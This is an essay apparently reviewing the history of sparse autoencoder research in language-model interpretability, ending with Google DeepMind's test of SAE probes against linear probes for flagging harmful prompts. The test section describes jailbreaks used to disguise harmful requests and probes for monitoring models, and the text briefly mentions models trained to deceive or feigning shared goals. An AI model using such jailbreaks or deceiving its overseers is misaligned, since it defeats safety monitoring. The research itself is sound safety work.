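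The same document shows that Olah was not committed to the simplest form of the strong version. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange some concepts in circles and use them for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. When the researchers moved a model's activations around a circle, the model's answers changed as predicted. A circle needs two dimensions, so this is a counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Olah responded by revising the definition to allow features with several dimensions, provided that features combined by addition and became stronger by scaling. But if representations broke those rules, he said, it would be "back to the drawing board" for the field.

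By July 2024, Olah, one of the people most associated with the plan to list every feature, also doubted that a complete list was within reach. He thought that most features might be the "dark matter" of neural networks, too rare for any SAE to find without a major breakthrough. This is a reason for pessimism about the list even if the strong version is true.

The other reply is that SAEs never needed the strong version. Smith agrees, and suggests that the weak version and superposition are probably enough for SAEs to be useful. For example, Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping the directions in an SAE's dictionary, so the SAE helped to refute a simple form of the theory that had motivated SAEs.

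Whether this reply answers the critics depends on what the SAE is for. Finding an example of a worrying representation requires only that some such representations are directions and that the SAE happens to capture them. Guaranteeing that a model contains nothing worrying requires the strong version to be true, the latents to be understandable, and the dictionary to be complete. Smith draws this distinction between existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees. The weak version justifies building SAEs and seeing what they find, but it gives much less support to the larger goal of a complete account of a model.

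## How much work sparse autoencoders attracted, and why

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis gave researchers enough reason to try SAEs, and the work grew quickly. In about eighteen months, researchers went from testing SAEs on artificial data to applying them to GPT-4.

### From toy data to GPT-4

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote that recent results from Anthropic, which suggested that networks store features in superposition, had motivated them to look for a method that could identify those features. They were surprised that a method as simple as an SAE worked on their artificial data.

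Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in September 2023, using two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. None of the researchers listed a large AI company as an affiliation. The dictionary in their main interpretability test had 1,024 latents for activations with 512 dimensions. Because the encoder and decoder shared weights, it had only about half a million parameters to train, so a small group could do the work.

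They also tested whether their latents were useful for changing a model's answer. Given a story in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should say that the snack goes to Bob. The researchers edited the activations to make the model respond as if Vanessa were in the story instead of Bob. To do this, they needed to change fewer SAE latents than principal components, which come from a standard statistical method for splitting data into directions. The early evidence included comparisons with other methods, though not with methods trained on labelled examples.

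A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic announced that they had found better units of analysis than neurons in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They presented this as a path to breaking complex networks into parts people could understand.

Researchers then applied SAEs to much larger models. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Its 22 authors included Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the independent project the year before. In June, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an SAE trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

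| Work | Date | Model | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | 1,024 in the main test |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Up to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million |

The number of latents overstates what some of these SAEs learned. In large SAEs, many latents stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI called a latent dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. They noted that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive. Their own SAE was less than half that size, but only 7% of its latents were dead, which left nearly 15 million alive.

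### Papers, people and money

The number of SAE papers rose steeply after 2023, but no count covers the whole field. The table combines the 138 SAE studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues with figures from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which classified papers at five major AI conferences by keyword.

| Year | SAE studies in the survey | Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability | All papers at those conferences |
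|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 13 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 18 | 27 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | 53 | 100 | 19,800 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | not counted | not counted |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve. They selected studies about language, mainly from 2024 onwards, and dated each by its final published version, so Cunningham and colleagues' paper counts as 2024 although it first appeared in September 2023. Some of the apparent growth in 2025 and 2026 therefore reflects earlier work.

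The conference figures cover all of mechanistic interpretability, so they are only a rough guide to work on SAEs. The field grew 3.7-fold in 2025 but still accounted for only about one paper in 200. Khanbayov and Kurban found faster growth in several other topics, including video generation and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering. Superposition had nothing to do with most of those increases, so rapid growth alone is weak evidence of its influence.

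Conference counts also miss important work. Anthropic published its main SAE papers on its own website, and much of the debate took place in blog posts. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a database search for "mechanistic interpretability" found only 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024.

Staff numbers would be a better measure of investment, but the available ones are guesses. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers worked on SAEs and closely related methods, and more than 100 on interpretability as a whole. Each entry took about an hour to write and used only public information. The following year's edition raised the estimate to between 50 and 100 in its *Sparse Coding* entry. Taken at face value, these ranges allow for anything from no growth to a tenfold increase.

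The 2025 estimate also includes some critics. The entry names Thomas Heap, whose work questioned whether SAE results depend on what a model has learned. The same edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked in its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) category, which uses simpler tools such as probes and steering on specific safety problems. The two groups overlap, so adding the estimates would count some people twice.

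A rough outside estimate put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time researchers in 2025. By that estimate, between 8% and 17% of them worked on SAEs. The share would be much smaller under a broader definition of the field. The 2024 reviewers, for example, counted more than 1,000 people who were training models to behave better, most of them at AI companies.

No reliable total exists for spending on SAEs. The 2024 reviewers wrote "N/A. Millions?" for publicly announced SAE funding in 2023 and 2024, and said roughly everyone in the field was funding the work. They gave exact figures for some smaller programmes that depended on grants, such as $2,642,273 for interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. AI companies trained the largest SAEs themselves, and their spending on salaries and computing does not appear in lists of grants.

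The evidence therefore suggests that investment in sparse autoencoders was large for interpretability research but small for AI research as a whole. The evidence is too imprecise to show how much of the effort was excessive.

### What a bandwagon would look like

People can crowd into a research topic because each has good evidence for it, or because each assumes that the others do. Economists call the second process an information cascade, in which people copy others' choices even when their own evidence favors a different one.

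Suppose a new method has a 50% chance of being useful. Researchers decide one at a time whether to work on it. Each first runs a pilot study that gives the right answer two times out of three. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their pilot results.

The first two researchers get positive results from their pilots and take up the method. The third gets a negative result but can infer that the first two were positive. The negative result cancels out one of the positive ones, leaving odds of two to one in favour of the method, so the third researcher takes it up too. The fourth can't tell whether the third's result was positive or negative, so faces the same calculation and also takes it up. From then on, everyone takes up the method regardless of their own result.

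If all eight pilots after the first two were negative, all ten researchers would still be working on the method. If they had published their results, they would have known that it had only about a 1.5% chance of being useful. The mistake happens even though each researcher reasons sensibly, because they can see what the others chose to work on but not what the others found.

A cascade can also lead people to a good method, so you can't tell from a method's later success or failure whether one occurred. Better evidence would be whether researchers could see each other's results, whether they joined despite disappointing results of their own, and how they responded to new public evidence. Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the example, the public record holds the equivalent of two positive pilots, so three published negative ones would outweigh them.

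By the first of these tests, the early history of SAEs looks more like ordinary science. In *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a separate group repeated the original experiment on artificial data, published its code, and listed two other replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. then reported interpretable latents in different language models within weeks of each other. OpenAI released code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2, an older public model, so outsiders could inspect the results.

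But these results did not settle whether SAEs were worth a large investment. The replications confirmed that an SAE could find features that researchers had put into artificial data, and the language model studies showed that many latents were easier to interpret than neurons. Neither showed that an SAE was the best tool for a practical job. In 2024, Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called SAEs very promising and a focus for many of the top teams, but said they had not yet been shown to beat baselines in a fair comparison on a real-world task.

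One of the most influential supporters was open about the missing evidence, which makes a pure cascade less likely. People could join knowing that the case was incomplete, though they may still have taken the top teams' interest as a sign that it would turn out well.

There is little evidence about disappointing private results. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reports that SAEs had not helped at all with studying small recurrent networks. But this was one person's experience, and Garriga-Alonso had not followed the excitement at its height. Demonstrating a cascade would require knowing what many researchers had found in their own early tests and why they carried on.

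Opinion among specialists turned quickly. Garriga-Alonso describes strong enthusiasm in 2023 and especially 2024, followed by conversations with people who said that SAEs didn't work. The turning point seemed to be Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. A single announcement could reverse a cascade, but this one also contained new experimental evidence, which would change a careful researcher's mind too.

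Outside that group, SAE research did not collapse as expected. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes more SAE studies from the first nine and a half months of 2026 than from all of 2025. Some of these had long been in progress, but the work also spread to new areas. The number of studies mainly about speech or multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, rose from 1 to 11.

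SAEs also became easier to work on as more people used them. A newcomer in 2025 could download dictionaries that would have cost a great deal to train and compare a new design with several published ones. This gave researchers a reason to work on SAEs even if they ignored what others thought of them. It could also lead to over-investment, because each researcher would choose the topic with the best tools and nobody would build tools for other topics.

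### Theory, people and prestige

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey places the superposition story at the centre of the history of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey adapts Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists solve puzzles within a shared framework until accumulated problems cause a crisis, and divides the field into two smaller "waves" of this kind.

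In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons and ran into trouble with polysemantic ones. Sharkey credits "Toy Models of Superposition" with starting the second wave by prompting a search for a practical solution, which SAEs then seemed to provide. SAEs also had problems, such as the shrinkage of latent values, and a flurry of papers tried to fix them. By 2025, Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis. The unsolved problems included the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature and mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey saw the Google DeepMind report as the final setback that brought on the crisis.

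Sharkey co-wrote the first report and so was in a good position to know why people started working on SAEs. But Sharkey had since moved to a rival method, which breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations, and presented it as a possible third wave. The talk also came with a warning that it was vague and subjective. Its account of how the work began is stronger evidence than its claim that the whole approach was in crisis, because the account matches what researchers wrote at the time.

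Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the topic's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. The 2025 Shallow Review offers some support for this, since Nanda co-authored 12 of the 43 outputs it lists under sparse coding. Many of the other co-authors worked outside Nanda's company, so no company's strategy can explain that pattern by itself.

Those 12 papers also suggest that Nanda did more than spread enthusiasm for SAEs. They include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs against simpler methods, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The same network of researchers helped make SAEs popular and produced much of the evidence against them, as one would hope if a mentor had directed people to a promising question rather than a fixed answer.

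Nanda's influence is hard to separate from that of the superposition story. In a public talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda introduced SAEs as the team's current focus and as a tool for resolving superposition. A student who took up SAEs after hearing the talk might truthfully name either Nanda or the theory as the reason.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, puts more weight on deference to Anthropic as an explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argued that the attention interpretability gets should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In a later comment, he criticised what seemed to be a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah and called the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable.

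Hendrycks also suggested that the field appeals to "neats", researchers who like tidy, principled explanations, rather than "scruffies", who are happier with methods that work for unclear reasons. Superposition would suit neats because its geometry is exact and, if the theory is right, a confusing neuron is a mixture of clear concepts.

Olah's prominence probably helped SAEs attract work. Olah co-authored both the toy model paper and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and an unknown researcher with the same ideas might have waited longer for an audience. But Hendrycks offers no direct evidence about why particular people or funders chose SAEs. Hendrycks had helped develop a competing approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Google DeepMind and OpenAI competed with Anthropic and had their own money, so they did not need its approval.

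Hendrycks's longer history also weakens the case for blaming superposition in particular. It describes more than a decade of interpretability methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. Most of these methods came before the toy models. If researchers were always likely to get excited about the next method that promised to explain how models work, the superposition story may only have determined which method they chose.

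In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field named mechanistic interpretability as one of the research directions that excited them most.

### Scores that were easy to improve

SAEs gave researchers plenty of well-defined problems. For example, they could look for a design that gave a more accurate reconstruction with the same number of active latents, or an equally accurate one with fewer. They could measure both accuracy and the number of active latents automatically and plot the results. Problems like this make manageable first projects, especially compared with a vague goal such as understanding how a model reasons.

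Many researchers worked on SAE design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Gated SAEs, which separate the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. Gao and colleagues developed TopK SAEs for language models, and BatchTopK followed, sharing a fixed number of active latents across a batch of inputs. By the survey's classification, 61 of its 138 studies were mainly about designing SAEs or about methods for studying their latents, and only 17 were mainly about safety or alignment. The survey is not a random sample, but it suggests that much of the effort went into the tool itself.

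That can be sensible, since a poor tool may need years of work before it is useful. But a better score may not mean a more useful tool. Gao and colleagues raised the same problem with unlimited dictionaries as Lewis Smith did, and wrote that the real aim was to find features useful for applications.

Their results also include a score that makes SAEs look better than they are. To see how much information an SAE preserves, researchers can replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. They often compare this with the damage caused by setting the activations to zero, and report the percentage recovered. Suppose a model's normal error is 2.00, and zeroing the activations raises it to 12.00. If the reconstruction gives an error of 2.18, it has recovered 98.2% of the difference.

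Those error figures are invented, but 98.2% is the real score of OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The score is relative to zeroing the activations, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues therefore recommended the comparison by computing power.

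They also tried to measure usefulness more directly, by looking for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment. Larger SAEs generally did better, and the latents predicted the answers better than individual entries of the residual stream did. But individual entries were a much weaker baseline than the one Google DeepMind later used, an ordinary linear probe, which can combine all the entries.

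By June 2024, the OpenAI team knew that the standard scores were inadequate and had begun to look for better ones. This fits the view that the field was responding to evidence, but slowly, and that its easiest problems were not necessarily its most important ones.

The Google DeepMind team had a more ambitious reason for starting. It later explained that it had hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation. A researcher could then read any point in a model's computation as a short list of concepts, which would make many other interpretability problems easier.

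This hope depends on the strong version of the superposition story. If only some of an activation consists of sparse, readable features, as the weak version allows, an SAE can help with that part but can't make every activation readable. To justify the attempt, the team only needed to think that the strong version might be true and that success would be valuable enough.

### Casper's predictions and the charge of overselling

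On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, Casper judged that it had fulfilled the first three and none of the other seven. The third was that the paper would include a proof of concept for a useful type of task. One of the unfulfilled predictions was that it would demonstrate that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

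Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p for each one it did not, where p was the probability Casper had assigned to that prediction. Unlikely successes therefore earned more than expected ones. The total was −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed.

The score is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. It equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities Casper had assigned to all ten, so Casper expected 3.74 successes and counted 3, a shortfall of less than one prediction. The three that came true were the only ones Casper had considered more likely than not, which suggests that Casper understood the research programme well. The score also depends on which ten predictions Casper chose to list.

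Casper's main objection, which did not depend on the score, was that Anthropic had shown many striking examples but had not compared SAEs with other ways of editing or controlling a model. Casper thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" went further than the evidence, and that the paper neglected earlier work on how convincing interpretations can be illusions. Casper had also begun to worry that "safety washing" (using safety research to improve a company's image) might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

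As an example of the consequences, Casper cited a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes. One commenter replied that the venture capital firm a16z was responsible for the claim, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Olah, for instance, had told the *New York Times* that many other challenges remained. Casper agreed this was basically fair, but thought researchers should write more defensively when others might misuse their statements.

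Other readers defended the paper itself. Some said it was important to find out whether the method worked on a large model, and that outsiders could not run that experiment. This is a good reply to the complaint that the paper had achieved little, because before May 2024 it was still possible that SAEs would fail on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Another reader asked why Anthropic's steering examples did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen which behaviours to edit after seeing which latents they had found. A fairer test would be to choose the edits in advance and compare the SAE with existing methods. Casper acknowledged that this comparison would be difficult, because an SAE is expensive to train but can then serve many purposes.

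One defender argued that eye-catching results were valuable partly because they built excitement for interpretability research. Golden Gate Claude, which Garriga-Alonso mentions in recounting the excitement of that period, was one such result. A demonstration can be both real and good publicity, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic misled anyone. But a memorable example doesn't necessarily help people decide whether to invest.

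Casper thought SAEs might provide useful clues about models and did not reject them altogether. In October 2024, Casper made eight more predictions about the next major SAE paper. The missing comparisons were therefore being discussed publicly well before Google DeepMind's announcement. People who entered the field in late 2024 could have read the criticism, though they may have missed it or disagreed with it.

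### How much of the surge the story explains

The evidence that superposition motivated work on SAEs is strongest for the first projects. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge said that the superposition results had prompted their search. Cunningham and colleagues said they aimed to identify the directions that superposition would create. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) described the earlier reports as responses to the toy models. All of them wrote this before SAEs became popular, so they were not making up a justification for following a trend.

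Similar methods had existed for years without setting off a surge of research. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention 2018 work on sparse, interpretable sentence embeddings. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied sparse dictionary learning to every layer of a language model's residual stream. The superposition story gave the method a purpose it had lacked, by explaining why neurons were confusing and why a larger dictionary might help.

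This comparison is suggestive, but other things also changed after 2021. Language models became far more capable and widely used, which gave people more reason to understand them. Anthropic also brought money, staff and publicity that the earlier projects lacked.

The timing suggests that the superposition story played a smaller role in the later growth of SAE work. The toy model paper appeared in September 2022, but only a few small groups seem to have worked on SAEs over the following year. Many more researchers joined after October 2023, when they could examine interpretable latents from language models, and the number grew in 2024 with the results from Claude and GPT-4. If the theory alone had been enough to attract people, more should have joined sooner.

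Yet the theory affected what those results seemed to mean. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is interesting in itself, but someone who accepted the superposition story could see it as one entry in an inventory of everything the model represented. That made each larger dictionary look like progress towards a complete list. Olah reasoned this way when he estimated how many San Francisco features remained to be found. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI argued similarly for their 16 million latents, hypothesising that representing GPT-4's state faithfully would require large numbers of sparse features because the model had such broad capabilities.

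The superposition story therefore probably started the work and encouraged researchers to scale it up. It is less likely to explain why so many others followed. By late 2024, a new researcher could find an enthusiastic mentor, free dictionaries and a score to improve, and could write a paper about SAEs without having any opinion on superposition.

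## Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes and its decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs before it tested them against linear probes. In a 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Smith and colleagues wrote the next update, published in March 2025, as a collection of informal notes that the team thought unsuitable for a paper but useful to other researchers.

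### Why the team chose a practical test

The team could not check its SAEs directly because it had no list of the model's true features. The latents had far more structure than chance would produce, but they also had obvious flaws. For example, typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, would activate some that did not quite fit any clear explanation.

Smith and colleagues had already stopped expecting SAE latents to turn out to be the model's true concepts, which had been one argument for SAEs. They thought current SAEs were far from this goal and were not sure that such concepts existed. But SAEs could still be useful, because a decent approximation of what a model is doing may be enough to debug a strange behaviour or tell whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

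To find out whether SAEs were good enough for this, the team looked for a task that it could measure objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that might suit SAEs. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs only came close to a well-built baseline, as long as they worked in a different way.

They chose an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, training a probe on one kind of data and testing it on another. A linear probe should have the advantage on familiar data, because it is trained on labels and can use every entry of the activations. But this flexibility might make it less accurate on unfamiliar data, because it can also pick up many faint cues that happen to accompany the label in the training data, such as formatting quirks, and that may be useless or misleading elsewhere.

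The team expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and expected an SAE to have latents for them. A probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the most important concepts, so it should transfer better to new data.

### How the test worked

The probes had to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, not predict whether the model would refuse. A harmful request was labelled harmful even if it got past the model's safeguards.

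For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, which researchers use to test models' safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The OOD data came from other sources, including a different set of harmful requests, an internal set of chat data, and harmless prompts that sound toxic, which models often refuse by mistake.

The team then made the task harder. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. It also made some alarming prompts harmless by changing the request, for example to ask only how many words the text contained. A detector that reacted just to alarming words would misclassify these harmless prompts. The training data included four of the jailbreaks and two of the changes of request. The OOD data used two new jailbreaks and two new changes of request, and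 the team tended to save the stronger jailbreaks for it. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (held-out data of the same kind as the training data) and 3,850 OOD examples.

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and probes worked most reliably at layer 20. Each token in a prompt has its own activations, so the team also had to choose which ones to use. Taking each value's maximum over the whole prompt worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's message worked about as well. The team suspected that the model gathers information about the request at that token.

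The team tried two methods of choosing the k latents for a probe. One ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless training prompts. The other fitted a probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and then retrained it without the penalty on the latents that still had nonzero weights. The two methods gave similar results, and both chose latents automatically, without anyone having to understand what the latents meant.

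### The linear probe won

The linear probe was almost perfect on all three datasets. In a second test, also reported in the table, the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations.

| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss when probing the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
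| Loss when probing the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the out-of-distribution data, the linear probe would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. The team was surprised that such a simple method did so well on a seemingly complex task, and suggested that AI companies could use linear probes to monitor their models cheaply.

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best one came close to the linear probe on OOD data in some cases. Probes on several latents did better. Smith and colleagues wrote in their summary that about 20 latents were enough to fit the training data, but in their detailed results that five or more largely closed the gap. These probes worked well on held-out data of the same kind but distinctly worse on OOD data. The team had predicted that the linear probe would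 learn misleading cues and the sparse probes would transfer.

The SAEs may have performed worse than the linear probe because of their training data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations while it read ordinary text, not while it answered users, so they might have missed features specific to conversations. The team retrained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both approaches helped by a similar amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

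The team also tried adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's training data, and resetting some of the latents so they could learn new features. Neither made a significant difference. Smith and colleagues found this curious and thought their measurements might be too noisy to reveal small improvements. These attempts make it less likely that the SAEs failed only because they hadn't been trained on the right text, but the team didn't change the basic design.

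A linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction can use all of the reconstruction's entries, so any shortfall comes from what the SAE lost or distorted, not from a limit on the number of latents. The shortfall was tiny on familiar data but much larger on OOD data. If the figures are differences in AUROC, the OOD scores were about 0.951 for the original SAE and 0.960 for the fine-tuned one. The linear probe on the model's activations wrongly ranks about one pair of OOD prompts in 1,000, while a probe on reconstructions would wrongly rank about one in 20 with the original SAE and one in 25 with the fine-tuned one. The SAEs seem to have discarded information that was hardly needed to recognise familiar requests but mattered for new ones.

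The experiment favoured the linear probe in one respect. The probe's baseline was 0.999, so an SAE could at best roughly tie with it. The test could therefore hardly reveal an advantage for SAEs, though it could still expose a weakness. A task on which linear probes transferred badly would have given SAEs more room to outperform them. The test also covered only one concept in one model, and the team said that it could not confidently extrapolate to every OOD task. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found broadly similar results on many more datasets.

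### The question-mark latent

SAEs were more useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at which latents best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team then examined the datasets and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions.

To take an invented example of such a flaw, suppose that 60% of the harmless prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are. A rule that calls every prompt without a question mark harmful would have an AUROC of 0.8, even though it doesn't measure harm. In a new dataset where half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones were questions, its AUROC would fall to 0.5, no better than guessing.

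The researchers found other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the main comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from a clean-up the team had done with SAEs. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned some of the misleading cues and done worse on the OOD data. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

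The Google DeepMind team was not sure it would have noticed the missing questions using linear probes alone, without reading the data by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores. SAEs were therefore a convenient way to find the problem, but perhaps not the only one.

The flaw was in the data, not the model, so an SAE trained on a different model could also find it. For example, a company could use the public SAEs for Gemma 2 to check a dataset before training a larger model on it.

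### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues explained the result by distinguishing what a probe can learn from its training data. It can learn noise, meaning accidents of the particular examples. It can learn spurious correlations, which hold throughout one kind of data but not elsewhere. Or it can learn the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both the linear probe and the probes on several latents did almost perfectly on held-out data of the same kind, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations, or captured less of the true signal. The team suggested several possible reasons:

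- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it.
- The SAE may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from its dictionary.
- The SAE may represent spurious cues just as well as meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents gives it no reason to choose the right ones.

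The team guessed that a mixture of these causes was responsible. If the latents were impure or missing, better SAEs might solve the problem. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, the problem is more fundamental, because people will want to detect harmful intent whether or not it is one of the model's basic concepts. Deleting suspicious latents might help with spurious cues, but the team had already done something equivalent by removing those cues from the data.

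Another possibility is that harmful intent is a vague category that depends on the values of whoever labels the data. The team pointed out that this would make it surprising for a linear probe to transfer so well.

These results don't refute the superposition story. The linear probe found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis would predict. The results contradicted the further expectation that a few entries in a learned dictionary would express the same distinction. The dictionary may be poor, or the model may spread the concept over many features, and this experiment can't show which.

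In the comments on Smith and colleagues' post, a reader argued that the test was unfair because it measured how well SAEs capture a human concept, when an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. If the model's concept of harm differed from the human labels in a few cases, a latent that captured it perfectly would do worse at predicting those labels than a linear probe trained on them, even though the latent would be a better guide to how the model thinks. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. This would be a better test of whether SAEs explain models, but it wouldn't help a company that wants to catch harmful requests as people define them.

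The same reader argued that a probe on latents could learn only some of the rules a linear probe can, because an SAE loses information and is basically linear. The reader is right about the information, since a reconstruction can't contain more than the original activations. But the encoder is nonlinear, so a probe on latents can also express some rules that a linear probe can't, as in the example of French and the dog. This possible advantage didn't help the SAE enough here.

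### What the team decided

The team lowered the priority of research on understanding and improving SAEs "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and said it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". It might return to this research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws.

Smith and colleagues called the results of the probing experiment disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). SAEs had beaten clear baselines mostly on niche tasks, such as those involving regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing uses for them.

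This argument's strength depends on how hard people had looked for practical uses of SAEs. Much SAE research had been about SAEs themselves, so that search may have been less thorough than the number of papers suggests. But the Google DeepMind team had chosen a task that it thought would suit SAEs, and linear probes still did better.

Smith and colleagues were more tentative in speculating that the whole field was over-invested than in deciding about their own team's work. The word "somewhat" appears in the body of the post but not in its summary, and they did not estimate how many people should have been working on SAEs. They also had doubts about related methods such as transcoders, which imitate the computation in part of a model instead of reconstructing its activations. They thought none of these methods was likely to transform interpretability soon, and plausibly none ever would.

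The DeepMind team still encouraged other researchers to work on SAEs. They wanted less effort spent on improving the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs fell short on practical tasks and whether anyone could fix it. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful example, a modest change to the training loss that seemed to reduce some known flaws. They also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs. If the latents are not the true units of a model's computation, giving up some quality to save money may be worthwhile.

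Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott began their May 2025 article for AI Frontiers by wrongly stating that Google DeepMind had deprioritised its work on mechanistic interpretability. Later in the article, they described the decision more accurately, as one about SAEs. The difference matters because they used the announcement to introduce an argument for scaling down the whole field.

The team moved to other interpretability projects, including comparing the internals of different models, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues still called interpreting the concepts in a language model's activations a crucial problem. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that mechanistic interpretability was still very useful, though not in the way Nanda had originally expected. The team later abandoned ambitious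 reverse-engineering but stayed in the field, turning to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls pragmatic interpretability.

### A result about SAEs, or about interpretability?

The announcement led to a debate on X between members of the team and other researchers. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later copied the debate into the comments on the post.

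Nanda said the original hopes were that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. He considered the first hope still promising and said the team had tested the others.

Marks disagreed that the experiment tested SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly broke activations down into understandable latents, a probe on a few of those latents might not transfer much better than an ordinary linear probe. Marks thought the team had instead tested a more general hypothesis, that classifiers transfer better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that hypothesis is false, the experiment shows a limit on what interpretability can do for classifiers, and a better SAE would not have changed the result.

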